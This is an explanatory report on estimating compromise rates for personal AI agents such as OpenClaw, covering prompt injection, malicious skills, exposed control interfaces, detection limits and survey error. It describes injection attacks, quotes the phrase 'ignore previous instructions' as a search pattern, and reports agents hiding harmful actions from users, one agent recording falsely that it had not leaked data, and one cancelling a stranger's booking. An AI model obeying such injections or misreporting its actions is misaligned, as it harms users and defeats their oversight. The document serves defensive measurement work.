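# Estimating compromise rates for personal AI agents when breaches go unnoticed

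## What counts as a compromise, and what a rate of compromise measures

A personal AI agent is an AI system that acts for one person and has standing access to resources such as their email, files, accounts and browser. Unlike a chatbot, which only returns text, it can send messages, move files and make bookings. Someone who gains influence over the agent can therefore use whatever access it has, often while the agent still completes the user's own task well. There appears to be no published compromise rate for personal agents as a whole, and obvious sources of evidence, such as complaints and satisfaction scores, depend on users noticing that something went wrong. Any estimate must first define which events to count, and out of what total.

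### OpenClaw as an example

OpenClaw is a free, open-source personal agent. The Austrian developer Peter Steinberger released it in November 2025 as Clawdbot, a weekend project for controlling a computer by WhatsApp message. Li, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *ASTELD*, report more than three million monthly active users by late April 2026. Many of them use it to organise an inbox or manage a calendar, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenClaw just gave everyone version 2.0 and it comes with major updates* (2026). The program runs on the user's own computer or in the cloud and uses a language model from a company such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google to decide what to do next.

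According to OpenClaw's security guide, the agent can run arbitrary commands on the computer, read and write files, use the network and, if the user connects WhatsApp, send messages to anyone. The guide also says that, by default, the agent runs commands without asking for approval, which the developers defend as intentional for a single trusted user. The agent has a long-term memory, so something it reads can affect its actions a month later. Much of this access is hard to remove without defeating the purpose of the product. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security specialist quoted in Scientific American's *OpenClaw* article, argues that agents need to read files, use credentials and execute commands to be useful.

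The agent's work also requires it to read emails, web pages and attachments written by strangers, and these enter the same model input as the user's request. OpenClaw labels outside content as untrusted, but the labels help only if the model follows them, and the developers say that prompt injection "is not solved".

Users extend the agent with skills. According to OpenClaw's *Skills* page, a skill is a folder containing a text file of instructions, often with supporting scripts, that teaches the agent how and when to use its tools. Users can install a skill with one command from ClawHub, the public registry, or from a code repository or local folder. OpenClaw's *ClawHub* page says that anyone with a sufficiently old account on GitHub, the code-hosting site, can publish to the registry, which runs automated checks on what they publish. In its installation guidance, OpenClaw advises users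 to treat third-party skills as untrusted code and read them first, but no one knows how many users do.

### Three routes in

The first route is indirect prompt injection, in which instructions are hidden in content that the agent reads. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (Wang, Ba and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent summarising a web page with hidden text that tells it to disclose other information in its context. OpenClaw's *Prompt injection* page points out that even if only the owner can message the agent, a search result or an email can carry the instructions. MITRE (2026), the US non-profit that maintains the ATLAS catalogue of attacks on AI systems, describes a demonstration by the security company HiddenLayer in which a web page led OpenClaw to run a script. The script planted instructions in the agent's future prompts, and the attacker could then send new commands from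 a remote server.

The second route is a malicious skill that the user installs. The skill doesn't have to break any protection, because the agent already treats its contents as guidance. TechRadar's *What are OpenClaw Skills?* reports that Cisco's researchers tested a third-party skill that sent data out without the user's knowledge.

The third route is the control interface. The owner directs an OpenClaw agent through a central server called the gateway. On an ordinary computer, the gateway accepts only local connections by default, according to OpenClaw's *Network exposure* page. Inside a container (a packaged environment common on rented servers), it listens on every network address, and some owners open it to the internet themselves. The current version will not start with the gateway exposed in these ways unless a password or token is set. But a stolen shared token gives its holder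 full control. In January 2026 a security researcher found hundreds of these interfaces on the public internet, read credentials for connected services from the configuration file, and gave the agent commands through its own chat window.

These routes overlap. One attack that MITRE investigated began with a click on a malicious link and used the victim's browser to reach a gateway that accepted only local connections. A count of internet-facing gateways would leave that victim out.

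### Drawing the line

From here on, a compromise is an event in which an outside party makes an agent act against its user, or takes data or credentials through the agent. A silent breach is a compromise that leaves no sign the user would ordinarily notice. The Cisco skill fits both definitions.

An agent that reads an email with hidden instructions and ignores them has encountered an attack but has not been compromised. The same is true if the agent tries to follow the instructions but the tool it needs is blocked. Both cases are encounters, which matter for estimation, but counting them as compromises would inflate the rate by including failed attacks.

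A vulnerability is a weakness that would allow a compromise. Li and colleagues found more than 100 security advisories for OpenClaw in public trackers by April 2026, but an advisory alone is not evidence that anyone lost anything. MITRE's February 2026 table labels prompt injection against OpenClaw "demonstrated", meaning that researchers have shown it works. It labels compromise through third-party software and theft through the agent's tools "realized", meaning that attackers have used the technique in the wild. The "realized" label establishes only that this has happened at least once.

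A count of advisories also omits compromises that involve no weakness as OpenClaw's maintainers define it. They usually close a report of prompt injection without action unless the injection also gets past a policy, a login or a sandbox (an isolated area for running code). This rule is defensible for sorting bug reports, since there may be no faulty code to fix, but an attacker who steals a user's mail through such an injection has still compromised that user. There is no reason to expect this omission to cancel the error of counting weaknesses that nobody exploited.

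Some harms involve no attacker. If someone switches on OpenClaw's diagnostic output in a group chat, it can show everyone in the group data that the model saw. By default, the agent also puts direct messages from different people into one shared conversation, so a reply to one person can include another's information. Simon Willison (2026) quotes a case in which OpenClaw, working on a gym waiting list, cancelled a stranger's place to move its user up. The stranger was treated unfairly, but no outside party turned the agent against its user. These failures should have a separate rate. How often they happen depends on settings and model behaviour, while the frequency of compromises also depends on how many people are attacking. A merged figure could change without anyone knowing which of these was the cause.

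Some cases are awkward under any definition. The researcher who read strangers' credentials in January got them through the agent, so the event counts as a compromise, though a study of criminal harm might reasonably exclude it. An implant like HiddenLayer's counts once, however many commands the attacker later sends. Data theft counts when the data leaves, whether or not the thief uses it.

### One set of events, several rates

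Incidence is the number of new compromises per unit of exposure. The natural unit for personal agents is the agent-year, one agent in use for one year. Prevalence is the share of agents that are compromised at a given moment.

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that 1,000 agents are in use for a whole year and that outsiders compromise 12 of them, once each. The incidence is 12 per 1,000 agent-years. If each compromise lasts one month before an update or a changed password ends it, then on an average day one agent in the 1,000 is in a compromised state, a prevalence of 0.1%. If each lasts six months, prevalence is 0.6% and incidence hasn't moved. When both are steady and prevalence is low, the relation is:

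prevalence ≈ incidence × average duration

How long a compromise lasts depends heavily on the route of attack. A malicious skill stays on the machine until someone removes it, so an inspection of many machines has a decent chance of finding it. An injected instruction that forwards one document may be over in seconds. An inspector who examined all 1,000 machines on a given day would almost certainly find no such theft in progress, even if it had happened to dozens of users that year. But a brief injection can have a lasting effect if it plants instructions in the agent's memory, since these can outlast the page they came from, as Wang and colleagues stress.

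The choice of denominator matters as much. Suppose each agent in the same invented population carries out 20 tasks a day, and the 1,000 agents together face 3,000 attack attempts over the year.

| Denominator | Total in the year | Rate from the same 12 compromises |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-years | 1,000 | 12 per 1,000 |
| Tasks | 7,300,000 | about 1.6 per million |
| Attack attempts met | 3,000 | 4 per 1,000 |

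All three figures are correct. A person deciding whether to run an agent for the next year wants the first. The per-task figure sounds the most reassuring, but it halves if users assign twice as many harmless tasks while the attacks stay the same. The per-attempt figure describes how well the agent resists attacks. If spammers send another 6,000 clumsy injections and every one fails, it drops from 0.4% to about 0.13%, even though the same 12 people have lost their data. A change in any of these rates is hard to interpret without the count behind it.

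A reported "rate per agent" can mean either the incidence of compromise or the share of agents compromised at least once. If the 12 compromises had all happened to four careless users, the incidence would still be 12 per 1,000 agent-years, but the share would be 0.4%.

### From encounter to report

Between an attack and a complaint lie several steps, and most events drop out along the way. The agent meets an attack. The attack succeeds. Something or someone detects a sign of it. The user recognises the sign as a breach. The user reports it. As a formula:

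reports = encounters × share that succeed × share detected × share recognised × share reported

Each share is a fraction of the cases left after the previous step. Detection and recognition are separate because a sign can exist without anyone understanding it. For example, an alert may sit in a log that nobody opens, or a user may see a strange login notice and assume it came from an old phone.

In the same illustration, 12 of the 3,000 encounters succeed. Signs surface in 6 of those cases, users understand the signs in 2, and one user files a report. If outsiders had instead compromised 100 agents and signs had surfaced in only 6% of cases, there could again be 6 detected, 2 recognised and one reported. The single report is consistent with both 12 compromises and 100, so telling them apart requires separate evidence about the steps between compromise and report.

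Methods of estimation differ mainly in which step they observe. User reports capture the last step, when the user notices a breach. Laboratory tests measure the share of attacks that succeed in encounters the testers set up themselves. Counts of malicious skills and open gateways measure opportunities for an encounter, which come before the first step. Activity records can show a successful theft whether or not the user notices it. So can canaries, which are planted false data, such as a fake password, whose use reveals that someone took it.

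"Encounter" needs a separate definition for each route of compromise. For injection, it can mean that the agent reads the hidden text, and for an open gateway, that a stranger tries to connect. Encounters with skills are harder to define because OpenClaw distinguishes between skills that are present on the machine, skills that have what they need to run, and skills that the agent can see. A download is weaker evidence of an encounter than any of these. In MITRE's account of a poisoned test skill, the researchers exploited flaws in the registry's interface, and the skill showed more than 4,000 downloads within an hour.

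A published rate can also combine two steps. OpenClaw cites a 2026 contest with 272,000 attacks on agents, in which an attack counted only if the agent both took the harmful action and hid it from the user. This rate of silent success will be lower than the rate from a test that counts every success against the same agents, even though the agents are no more secure.

### What a detector misses, and what zero means

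Two numbers describe any detector, whether a program that scans logs or a person who reads them. Sensitivity is the share of compromises it flags, and specificity is the share of uncompromised agents it leaves unflagged.

sensitivity = compromises flagged ÷ all compromises

specificity = uncompromised agents left unflagged ÷ all uncompromised agents

When compromises are rare, even a detector with high specificity can produce more false flags than true ones. In the invented population, a detector with 75% sensitivity and 98% specificity would flag 9 of the 12 compromised agents and about 20 of the other 988. The operator would see about 29 flags, a raw rate of 2.9% against a true rate of 1.2%, and more than two-thirds of the flags would be false. If no agents were compromised, the same detector would still flag about 20.

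Sensitivity is the harder of the two to measure because it requires knowing about compromises that the detector missed. For example, between February and May 2026, researchers at Unit 42, the threat-research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found five malicious skills that ClawHub's screening had not blocked. The screening's sensitivity was therefore below 100%, but its exact value is unknown because nobody knows how many malicious skills the registry held.

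A study may also find no compromises, but the true rate could still be above zero. The rule of three gives an upper limit for it. If the true probability of a compromise in each trial is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. This is the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval, because a true rate above it would produce at least one compromise in more than 95% of such studies. If a study finds no compromises among 300 agents over a year, the upper limit is about 1%, or 10 per 1,000 agent-years. Lowering the limit to 1 per 1,000 agent-years would require observing 3,000 agents for a year without finding a compromise.

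That arithmetic assumes the study would have caught every compromise that occurred. If the detector has sensitivity s, zero flags give a limit of about 3/(s × n). With 300 agents, the limit is 2% at a sensitivity of 50% and 10% at a sensitivity of 10%, which is too loose to be of much use. Sensitivity may be even lower for silent breaches, and if it is unknown, the limit can't be calculated.

The formula also assumes that trials are independent, which is hard to satisfy with agents. Two million tasks from a single agent are enough for the formula, but they reflect one person's inbox and habits, so the result can't be applied to anyone else. Sampling many agents helps only partly, because they often share a model or a popular skill. If 300 agents all run the same skill, they are closer to one trial than to 300 when estimating the risk from a poisoned update to that skill.

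## Why user reports and satisfaction miss silent breaches

User complaints, which most products already collect, can miss compromises. Most users see little of an agent's work beyond its final answer, and an attacker who can shape that answer can also remove the user's reason to complain.

### Attacks that stay out of the answer

Gray Swan AI, a company that tests AI systems for security flaws, ran a public competition with $40,000 in prizes for indirect prompt injections that made an agent do something harmful without letting the user know. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. OpenClaw's documentation cites this competition.

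Each scenario opened partway through a conversation in which a user had asked for something harmless. The participant wrote one piece of outside content the agent was about to read, such as an email, a code comment or part of a web page. In one scenario, the user asked the agent to check for urgent emails. The attack, placed in a fake marketing email, had to make the agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. If it worked, the user would get a tidy summary and miss the deadline.

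An attack generally counted as successful only if the agent did the harmful thing and its visible answer didn't give the attack away. A program checked the action, and a language model scored the answer. In some scenarios the answer also had to mislead the user about what the agent had done. Seven of the 41 scenarios checked only the action, so some of the recorded successes may have been visible to the user.

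By this standard, 8,648 attempts succeeded, or about 3%. The rate ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The next section covers newer results.

Dziemian and colleagues also break these rates into two parts. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and its answer passed the check in about 53% of those cases, which gives the 8.5%. Claude Opus 4.5 took the harmful action far less often, and its answer passed in only 24% of those cases.

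The 53% and the 24% are a poor guide to the share of breaches that a user would miss. An answer could fail because it lacked a convincing false excuse, even if it gave nothing away, and a user who is skimming might miss a faint hint that lost the attacker points. Both would make the real share of missed breaches higher. On the other hand, participants saw each answer before deciding whether to submit it for judging, so attempts that visibly failed may be missing from the count.

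Dziemian and colleagues warn that their results are an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are in a single turn, not a measure of how often attacks happen in the real world. Participants could read the whole conversation before writing their attack and knew the exact action they had to trigger, whereas someone sending a malicious email to strangers knows neither. The organisers also asked vendors to switch off the filters normally used with some of these models. But every model sometimes took the harmful action and still gave an answer that passed the check, and this result does carry over to ordinary use. Most agent products log the tools the agent used, but the logs are so long and complicated that few people could find the manipulation by reading one.

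The same thing can happen in a consumer product. *The Memory Heist* (Paul, 2026) shows a conversation with Anthropic's Claude assistant that looks ordinary. By the time Claude had finished its reply, it had sent Paul's full name, employer and answers to security questions to an outside server. Paul was both the attacker and the victim, so the demonstration doesn't show how often such thefts occur, but a user in the same position would have had nothing to report.

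### Finished tasks that leaked data

A company might hope to detect breaches by checking whether the agent completes its tasks, instead of relying on complaints. In June 2026 the AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea published relevant joint tests, which involved no attacker. In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Baek, Noh and colleagues gave three models 12 routine jobs, such as onboarding a new employee or booking a flight. The agents' working material included things they should not pass on, such as passwords and internal notes. Each institute built its own version of the test, ran every job ten times with each model, and scored the quality of the work and the handling of data separately.

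In the Singapore institute's runs, the agents did the work perfectly 203 times, but they broke at least one data-handling rule in 102 of those runs. In the Korean institute's runs, they did the work perfectly 184 times and broke at least one rule in 96 of them.

An agent's scores for doing the work and for following data rules can differ widely on the same job. In one job, a customer asks about a delayed laptop and presses the agent for the supplier's name and prices, which the agent must not share. In the Singapore runs, two of the three models did the work perfectly every time but also broke at least one data rule every time. The third followed all the rules every time but did the work slightly less well. A satisfaction survey would presumably have favoured the two that leaked, since the customer got what they asked for.

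The agent's own account can also be wrong. In a refund job, one agent recognised that it should keep a customer's internal risk flags private. It sent the flags to that customer anyway, then recorded that it had not revealed them, so anyone reading only its summary would have missed the disclosure.

These leaks are not compromises as defined earlier, because nobody was attacking. Most of the jobs were office work, and the institutes deliberately placed sensitive data where the agents would come across it, so a figure of about half should not be expected in ordinary use. Still, the tests show that a completed task is not a sign that no data leaked.

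### Working back from reports

Suppose one million agents are in use for a year and outsiders compromise 1% of them, once each. Users notice 5% of the compromises and report 20% of the ones they notice. These numbers are invented. "Notice" here combines the detection and recognition steps from the earlier formula.

1,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.05 × 0.20 = 100 reports

There were 10,000 compromises, so the reports undercount them a hundredfold. In principle the sum also works backwards:

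compromises = reports ÷ (share noticed × share of those reported)

The answer depends almost entirely on these two shares, and nobody appears to have measured either for personal agents. The combinations below are illustrations, and none is absurd.

| Share noticed | Share of those reported | Compromises implied by 100 reports |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 40% | 1,000 |
| 5% | 20% | 10,000 |
| 1% | 10% | 100,000 |

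Chance alone would move a count of 100 by only about 20 either way. Almost all of the uncertainty is in the multiplier, and collecting more reports does not reduce it.

Trends in reports are hard to interpret for the same reason. If a news story about agent security doubles the share of users who check their agent's activity, reports could double while the number of compromises stays the same. A fall in reports could mean that agents have become safer or that attacks have become harder to notice.

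Some reports will also be mistaken. If one in 10,000 of the 990,000 unaffected users wrongly blames the agent for something, that adds 99 false reports to the 100 true ones. Multiplying the total by 100 would then give nearly 20,000 compromises instead of 10,000.

Even the true reports are a skewed sample, because people are much more likely to notice an agent messaging all their contacts or spending their money than copying a tax return. A security team that learns about attacks only from user reports will tend to think that attackers prefer conspicuous attacks, and may build its defences accordingly. Reports can also disappear after users file them, as many reports of prompt injection against OpenClaw do.

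### Satisfaction scores

Satisfaction scores at least cover more people than complaints do, since a company can ask every user. Keep the compromise rate at 1%, and suppose that 95% of unaffected users and 93% of compromised users say they are satisfied. Bayes' rule, which updates a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the chance that a satisfied user has been compromised:

(0.01 × 0.93) ÷ (0.01 × 0.93 + 0.99 × 0.95) = 0.0093 ÷ 0.9498 ≈ 0.98%

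Before the user answers, the risk that their agent is compromised is 1%. A satisfied answer lowers it to 0.98%, and a dissatisfied answer raises it to about 1.4%, so more than 98% of dissatisfied users are unhappy about something other than a compromise.

The average satisfaction score is no better at revealing silent breaches. It would fall only from 95% with no compromises to 94.98% with 10,000 compromised users. Detecting a gap that small with ordinary statistical confidence would take nearly five million responses, more than the number of people using OpenClaw each month in April 2026. The company would also have to know exactly what the score would have been without any attacks, and a slow update or a price rise could easily move it by more than 0.02 percentage points.

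Even the two-point gap between the groups is too large. If the breaches are silent, both groups should be equally satisfied, so their answers give no information about who was compromised. Satisfaction might reveal something about breaches that ruin the task or empty a bank account, but users are most likely to report those anyway.

### How surveys can count too many

Surveys that ask people whether anyone has compromised their agent can count victims who noticed a breach but never reported it. They still miss victims who noticed nothing, and they can also produce a rate that is far too high.

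In 2011, Florêncio and Herley, in *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys*, used a standard breakdown of survey error to explain why estimates of online crime were so unreliable:

x − f[r] = (x − y) + (y − r) + (r − f[r])

Here x is the true average in the population, y is the true average among the people the surveyors contact, r is the true average among those who respond, and f[r] is the average of the answers they give. Sampling error, x − y, arises when the people contacted differ from the population. Non-response error, y − r, arises when the people who respond differ from those who ignore the survey. Response error, r − f[r], arises when the answers are untrue.

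When an event is rare, non-response error alone can make a survey's estimate badly wrong. The estimated rate is roughly the true rate times the ratio of the victims' response rate to everyone else's. If half of all victims respond but only a tenth of other people do, a true rate of 1% becomes nearly 5%. Florêncio and Herley suspect this happened in a 2007 survey of phishing (fake messages that trick people into giving up passwords) by the research firm Gartner. The survey's victim rate was about ten times higher than estimates made without surveys.

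Untrue answers are a worse problem. Let p be the true compromise rate, a the share of victims who say yes, and b the share of non-victims who say yes. Then:

share who say yes = (p × a) + ((1 − p) × b)

Suppose that 1% of users have been compromised, that 5% of them know it and say so in a survey, and that 1% of everyone else wrongly says yes. The survey result would be 1.04%, with 0.05 percentage points from victims and 0.99 from non-victims. This is close to the true rate only by luck, since about 95% of the people who said yes were never compromised. If the true rate doubled to 2%, the survey result would rise only to 1.08%.

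A bigger sample would only measure the 1.04% more precisely, which is why Florêncio and Herley argue that once liars outnumber real cases, nobody can form an accurate estimate "at any survey size". Taken literally, their claim is slightly too strong, because a researcher who knew the rate of false claims could subtract it, using the correction formula that a later section explains. In this example, though, an error of 0.1 percentage points in that rate would be twice as large as the real victims' entire contribution.

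False claims can be honest mistakes. Florêncio and Herley describe a respondent to a US government survey of identity theft who tried to include a $999,999 "theft of intellectual property". Honest confusion is even easier with agents, because a user whose password leaked from a shop's database may well blame the agent that also had the password.

Surveys of money lost are even less reliable, because a person can overstate a loss without limit but can't report a loss below zero. In a survey of 1,000 people scaled up to a population of 200 million, each respondent stands for 200,000 people, so one person who claims a $50,000 loss adds $10 billion to the national estimate. A survey of agent losses should publish the median alongside the mean, so readers can see whether a handful of answers produced most of the total.

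### A survey of organisations

In the Cloud Security Alliance's *82% of Enterprises Have Unknown AI Agents in Their Environments* (2026), 65% of respondents reported at least one incident related to AI agents in the past year. The alliance, an industry non-profit, surveyed 418 IT and security professionals in January 2026. Token Security, which sells security products for agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions.

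Five days before publishing that figure, the alliance published *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026), in which 47% of 445 respondents reported a security incident involving an agent in the past year. Another vendor, Zenity, paid for that survey, which ran in September and November 2025. Random samples of this size would each have a margin of error of about five points, so chance is unlikely to explain the 18-point gap. Incidents may have become more common between the surveys, or different kinds of people may have answered. The wording probably matters too, since an "AI agent-related incident" could include an agent deleting the wrong folder, which not everyone would call a security incident.

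Each term in the error formula gives a reason for caution about the 65%. The announcement omits how the alliance chose whom to contact, so readers can't judge the sampling error. It also omits the response rate. Volunteers may be unusually interested in the subject, perhaps because their own organisation has had trouble with agents. The sign-up page for the Cloud Security Alliance's *The Age of Autonomous Action*, which covers the same topics and is probably this survey, offered a prize draw for gift cards and headphones. The prizes might have attracted some less interested people, but they don't make the sample random.

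The answers could be wrong in either direction. Some 82% of respondents had discovered agents in the past year that they hadn't known about, and people who don't know about all their agents can't report every incident involving them. In the earlier survey, only 16% were highly confident that they could detect threats specific to agents. No respondent in the January survey reported an incident without material business impact, which is suspicious because some real incidents surely do no harm and others have effects that nobody notices. Either the questions excluded these incidents or the respondents never knew about them.

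Florêncio and Herley's warning about rare events has less force here, because an answer of 65% can't come mainly from 1% or 2% of people making things up. The bigger obstacle is the unit. The survey counted organisations, and an organisation may run any number of agents. If each agent had the same independent yearly chance q of an incident, an organisation with m agents would have at least one with probability 1 − (1 − q)ᵐ. Setting that to 65% gives:

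| Agents per organisation (invented) | Yearly chance of an incident per agent |
|---|---|
| 10 | about 10% |
| 100 | about 1% |
| 1,000 | about 0.1% |

So the headline figure fits per-agent rates that differ a hundredfold, even before allowing for the errors above. It also covers company agents and includes incidents with no attacker. It can't be used as a compromise rate for personal agents, but it is decent evidence that many security professionals believe their organisations have had trouble with agents.

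### Multipliers from other fields

Researchers in other fields have measured under-reporting by finding cases in a way that doesn't depend on anyone reporting them. In victim surveys, for example, criminologists ask a random sample of the public what crimes they have suffered and whether the police or another authority heard about each one. The share reported is the number of reported incidents divided by the number of incidents people describe.

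Buil-Gil, Trajtenberg and Aebi (2025), in *Measuring Cybercrime and Cyberdeviance in Surveys*, cite official estimates from the 2019–20 crime survey for England and Wales. People reported 49% of violent incidents but 4% of computer misuse incidents, which include viruses and unauthorised access to personal information. There was therefore about one report for every 25 computer misuse incidents that victims knew about.

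Drug-safety researchers face a similar problem, because doctors and patients report only some of the harmful reactions they notice. To estimate how many go unreported, researchers can follow a group of patients closely or search their medical records, count the reactions, and check how many reached the official reporting scheme. Sometimes a blood test reveals a reaction that the patient never felt. Detecting silent breaches requires something closer to the blood test, which doesn't rely on the victim noticing.

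The multiplier of about 25 for computer misuse may not apply to agents. Even within one survey, multipliers vary by type of crime, from about 2 for violence to about 8 for cyber-enabled fraud and 25 for computer misuse. People decide whether to report based on how much they lost, whether an insurer or bank requires it, and whether they think anyone will act. All of these could differ for someone whose agent forwarded a few emails.

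The multiplier also leaves out every breach that nobody noticed, because it comes from a victim survey, which finds only the unreported crimes that people know about. In the example with a million agents, multiplying the 100 reports by 25 gives 2,500, which is five times the 500 users who noticed a compromise and a quarter of the 10,000 who suffered one. A multiplier for agents would have to come from independently checking a sample of agents to find the compromises that their users missed.

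### What companies must report by law

Mandatory reporting could in principle replace complaints, since a company may see evidence that its users can't. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to report "critical safety incidents". Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) gives the deadline as 15 days from discovery, or sooner if there is an imminent risk of death or injury. Members of the public can file reports too.

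The law would not cover an ordinary theft from one user's agent. It covers theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), tampering with them, and loss of control of a model, but only if someone dies or is injured as a result. It also covers harm from a "catastrophic risk" and certain cases in which a model deceives its developer in a way that increases such a risk.

The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) includes theft in its definition of catastrophic risk, but only when a model acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that would be theft if a person did it. The harm must also exceed 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. A stolen inbox falls far below that threshold, and even thousands of separate thefts would probably not count, because each incident must meet the threshold on its own.

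New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and gives large developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. It also targets catastrophic harm, so it almost certainly would not cover the theft of one person's emails.

Both laws also place the duty on companies that develop the most advanced models, so it doesn't fall on a volunteer project such as OpenClaw, which relies on other companies' models. The model's developer may never see what happened on the user's computer, and California's deadline starts only when the developer discovers the incident.

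## Estimating the rate from attack frequency and attack success

Researchers can also estimate the compromise rate by measuring how often agents encounter attacks and what fraction of those attacks succeed, then multiplying the two. Unlike complaint counts, these measurements don't depend on users noticing a breach.

Suppose an agent reads n items in a year, such as emails, web pages and attachments. A share e of the items carry an attack, and each attack works with probability s, the attack success rate. (In the earlier formula for detectors, s meant sensitivity.) The chance that any one item compromises the agent is e × s. If the items are independent, the agent gets through the whole year safely with probability (1 − es)ⁿ, so:

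yearly risk = 1 − (1 − es)ⁿ

Suppose an agent reads 10,000 items a year, or about 27 a day. If 1 item in 100,000 carries an attack and 1% of attacks work, the yearly risk of compromise is about 0.1%. If 1 item in 10,000 carries an attack and 8% of attacks work, the risk is about 7.7%. Both sets of assumptions sound reasonable, but among a million agents the first implies about 1,000 compromised agents a year and the second about 77,000.

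When the risk is small, the formula gives almost the same answer as n × e × s, the expected number of compromises per agent-year. The difference grows with the risk because some agents are compromised more than once. With the 8% success rate above, 1,000 agents would have 80 compromises in a year, but only 77 of the agents would be compromised.

### Counting attacks on the web

The web is the easiest place to measure e, because anyone can download a large part of it. Common Crawl, a public archive, releases monthly snapshots of two to three billion pages. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) searched about half of the October 2025 snapshot, or 1.2 billion web addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites).

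Running an AI detector on that many pages would have cost too much, so the researchers searched for phrases instead. They collected wording from earlier research and published attacks, such as "ignore previous instructions", and swapped in other verbs and nouns to make 3,963 phrases. The search produced 27,860 matches, many of them from tutorials and articles about prompt injection. Two reviewers therefore grouped similar matches and checked whether the text worked as an instruction to a machine. They confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts.

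That is about 1 page in 124,000, close to the lower value of e in the illustration. But most of these injections would not compromise anyone. The table below shows their purposes, along with those of about 3,300 more injections found through two search engines for internet-connected servers. Some injections have more than one purpose.

| Purpose | Injections | Typical instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt AI systems | 8,894 | Return random numbers |
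| Protect content or personal data | 4,093 | Do not train on this page |
| Expose AI bots | 3,096 | Include a particular word in the reply |
| Unclear | 2,632 | Drop the current task and do something else |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 | Give only a positive review |
| Steal data | 13 | Reveal secrets or the developer's instructions |

The 13 theft attempts were on ten pages. Even if all ten were in the Common Crawl sample, they would make up 1 page in 120 million, and an agent reading 10,000 random pages a year would meet one about every 12,000 years. The "disrupt" row also contains 157 injections, on 141 pages, with commands such as deleting a database. Adding those pages raises e to at most 1 in 8 million.

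Promotion is harder to classify. An agent that recommends a worse product because of instructions on a web page has arguably acted against its user. Counting promotional pages as attacks would raise e to as much as 1 in 850,000, so the definition of an attack can by itself change e more than a hundredfold.

A few site owners also have a large effect on the count. One template, which tells the AI to write a story, appeared on 1,463 pages but only two hosts. At least 45% of the Common Crawl injections were in HTTP headers, the information a server sends with a page. These injections never reach the model if the agent gives it only the page's text.

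Google searched the same archive for common injection phrases, used its Gemini model to check whether the suspicious text looked out of place on the page, and had people review the results (Brunner, Liu and Pande, 2026, *AI threats in the wild*). The team found pranks, attempts to promote businesses and instructions meant to keep AI systems away. It found few attempts at data theft, and these were less sophisticated than attacks that security researchers had already published.

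Google repeated the scan on different snapshots and found a 32% rise in malicious injections between November 2025 and February 2026. If that pace continued, the number would triple in a year. But, as Khodayari and colleagues point out, Google gave no estimate of how common injections are, so its scan can't supply a value for e. The rise is also hard to judge without the counts, since it could easily be chance if it were from 50 cases to 66, but not if it were from 5,000 to 6,600.

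Some attackers have more serious aims. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, the security company Forcepoint found a page with full details of a PayPal payment and step-by-step instructions for agents that can spend money. Neither Forcepoint nor Google found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, but Forcepoint saw the same templates on several sites, which it took as a sign of organised tools.

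### Why a page count is not an encounter rate

Agents don't read random pages. Khodayari and colleagues found lower injection rates on the 10,000 most popular sites than on obscure ones, so an agent that mostly visits well-known sites should meet fewer injections than the page count suggests. But the rates were relatively high on some popular job and shopping sites, which are plausible places to send an agent. An estimate of e therefore has to weight each source by its share (w) of what the agent reads:

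e = (w₁ × e₁) + (w₂ × e₂) + …

Email could easily make up most of this sum. Suppose an agent reads 4,000 web pages and 6,000 emails a year, and that 1 in 100,000 of the pages and 1 in 2,000 of the emails contain an attack. It would meet 0.04 attacks a year on the web and three by email, so even a perfect count of web injections would cover only about 1% of its encounters. These rates are invented. Measuring the real rate for email would require data from email providers or from the agents themselves, because crawlers can't search private inboxes.

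Common Crawl also leaves out pages behind a login and most social media. Google has seen injections on social media but left them for a separate study.

Targeted attacks are even harder to count. Someone who wants one person's files can send that person a single message that never appears in public. A website can also show hidden instructions only to AI agents and send crawlers a harmless page.

Finally, a phrase search finds only the kinds of wording someone thought to search for. It can miss attacks in other languages, text inside images and attacks that don't look like instructions. The last group may be the most dangerous. *CLAWSAFETY* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested three web injections with the same delivery and visual style on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. The agent checked injected orders against other sources, but injected text worded as plain statements got past its defences.

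Three cases are weak evidence, but the phrases that make an attack easy to find may also make it easy to resist. If so, a phrase search would find many attacks that rarely work and miss a smaller number that often do.

Khodayari and colleagues reasonably call their count a lower bound on explicit text injections on the public web, but it is not a lower bound on the injections an agent encounters. An agent that stays on popular sites and never reads HTTP headers could encounter fewer than the count implies, while one that reads a lot of email could encounter far more.

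### Measuring how often attacks succeed

Ideally, s would come from the same attacks as e. Khodayari and colleagues did this on a small scale. They asked 13 models to summarise pages containing 100 of their injections, with four versions of each page, for a total of 5,200 runs.

Small models obeyed the injection in 8% of runs when they received the page as plain text. Closed commercial models obeyed in 0.6% of runs across all four versions of the page. The version mattered because plain text removes the signs that an instruction was hidden. Across all models, the rate fell from 3.9% to 1.1% when the page's code was included. Failed runs explain some of that drop, since about a fifth of the runs with the code failed, mostly because the page was too long for the model.

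At these rates, and with 1 injection per 124,000 pages, an agent that reads 10,000 random pages a year has a yearly risk of about 0.05% with a closed model and 0.6% with a small one. But this is the risk of obeying any injection, even one that asks for random numbers. The test also measured only what the models wrote, so it can't show whether an agent with tools would have sent a file or run a command.

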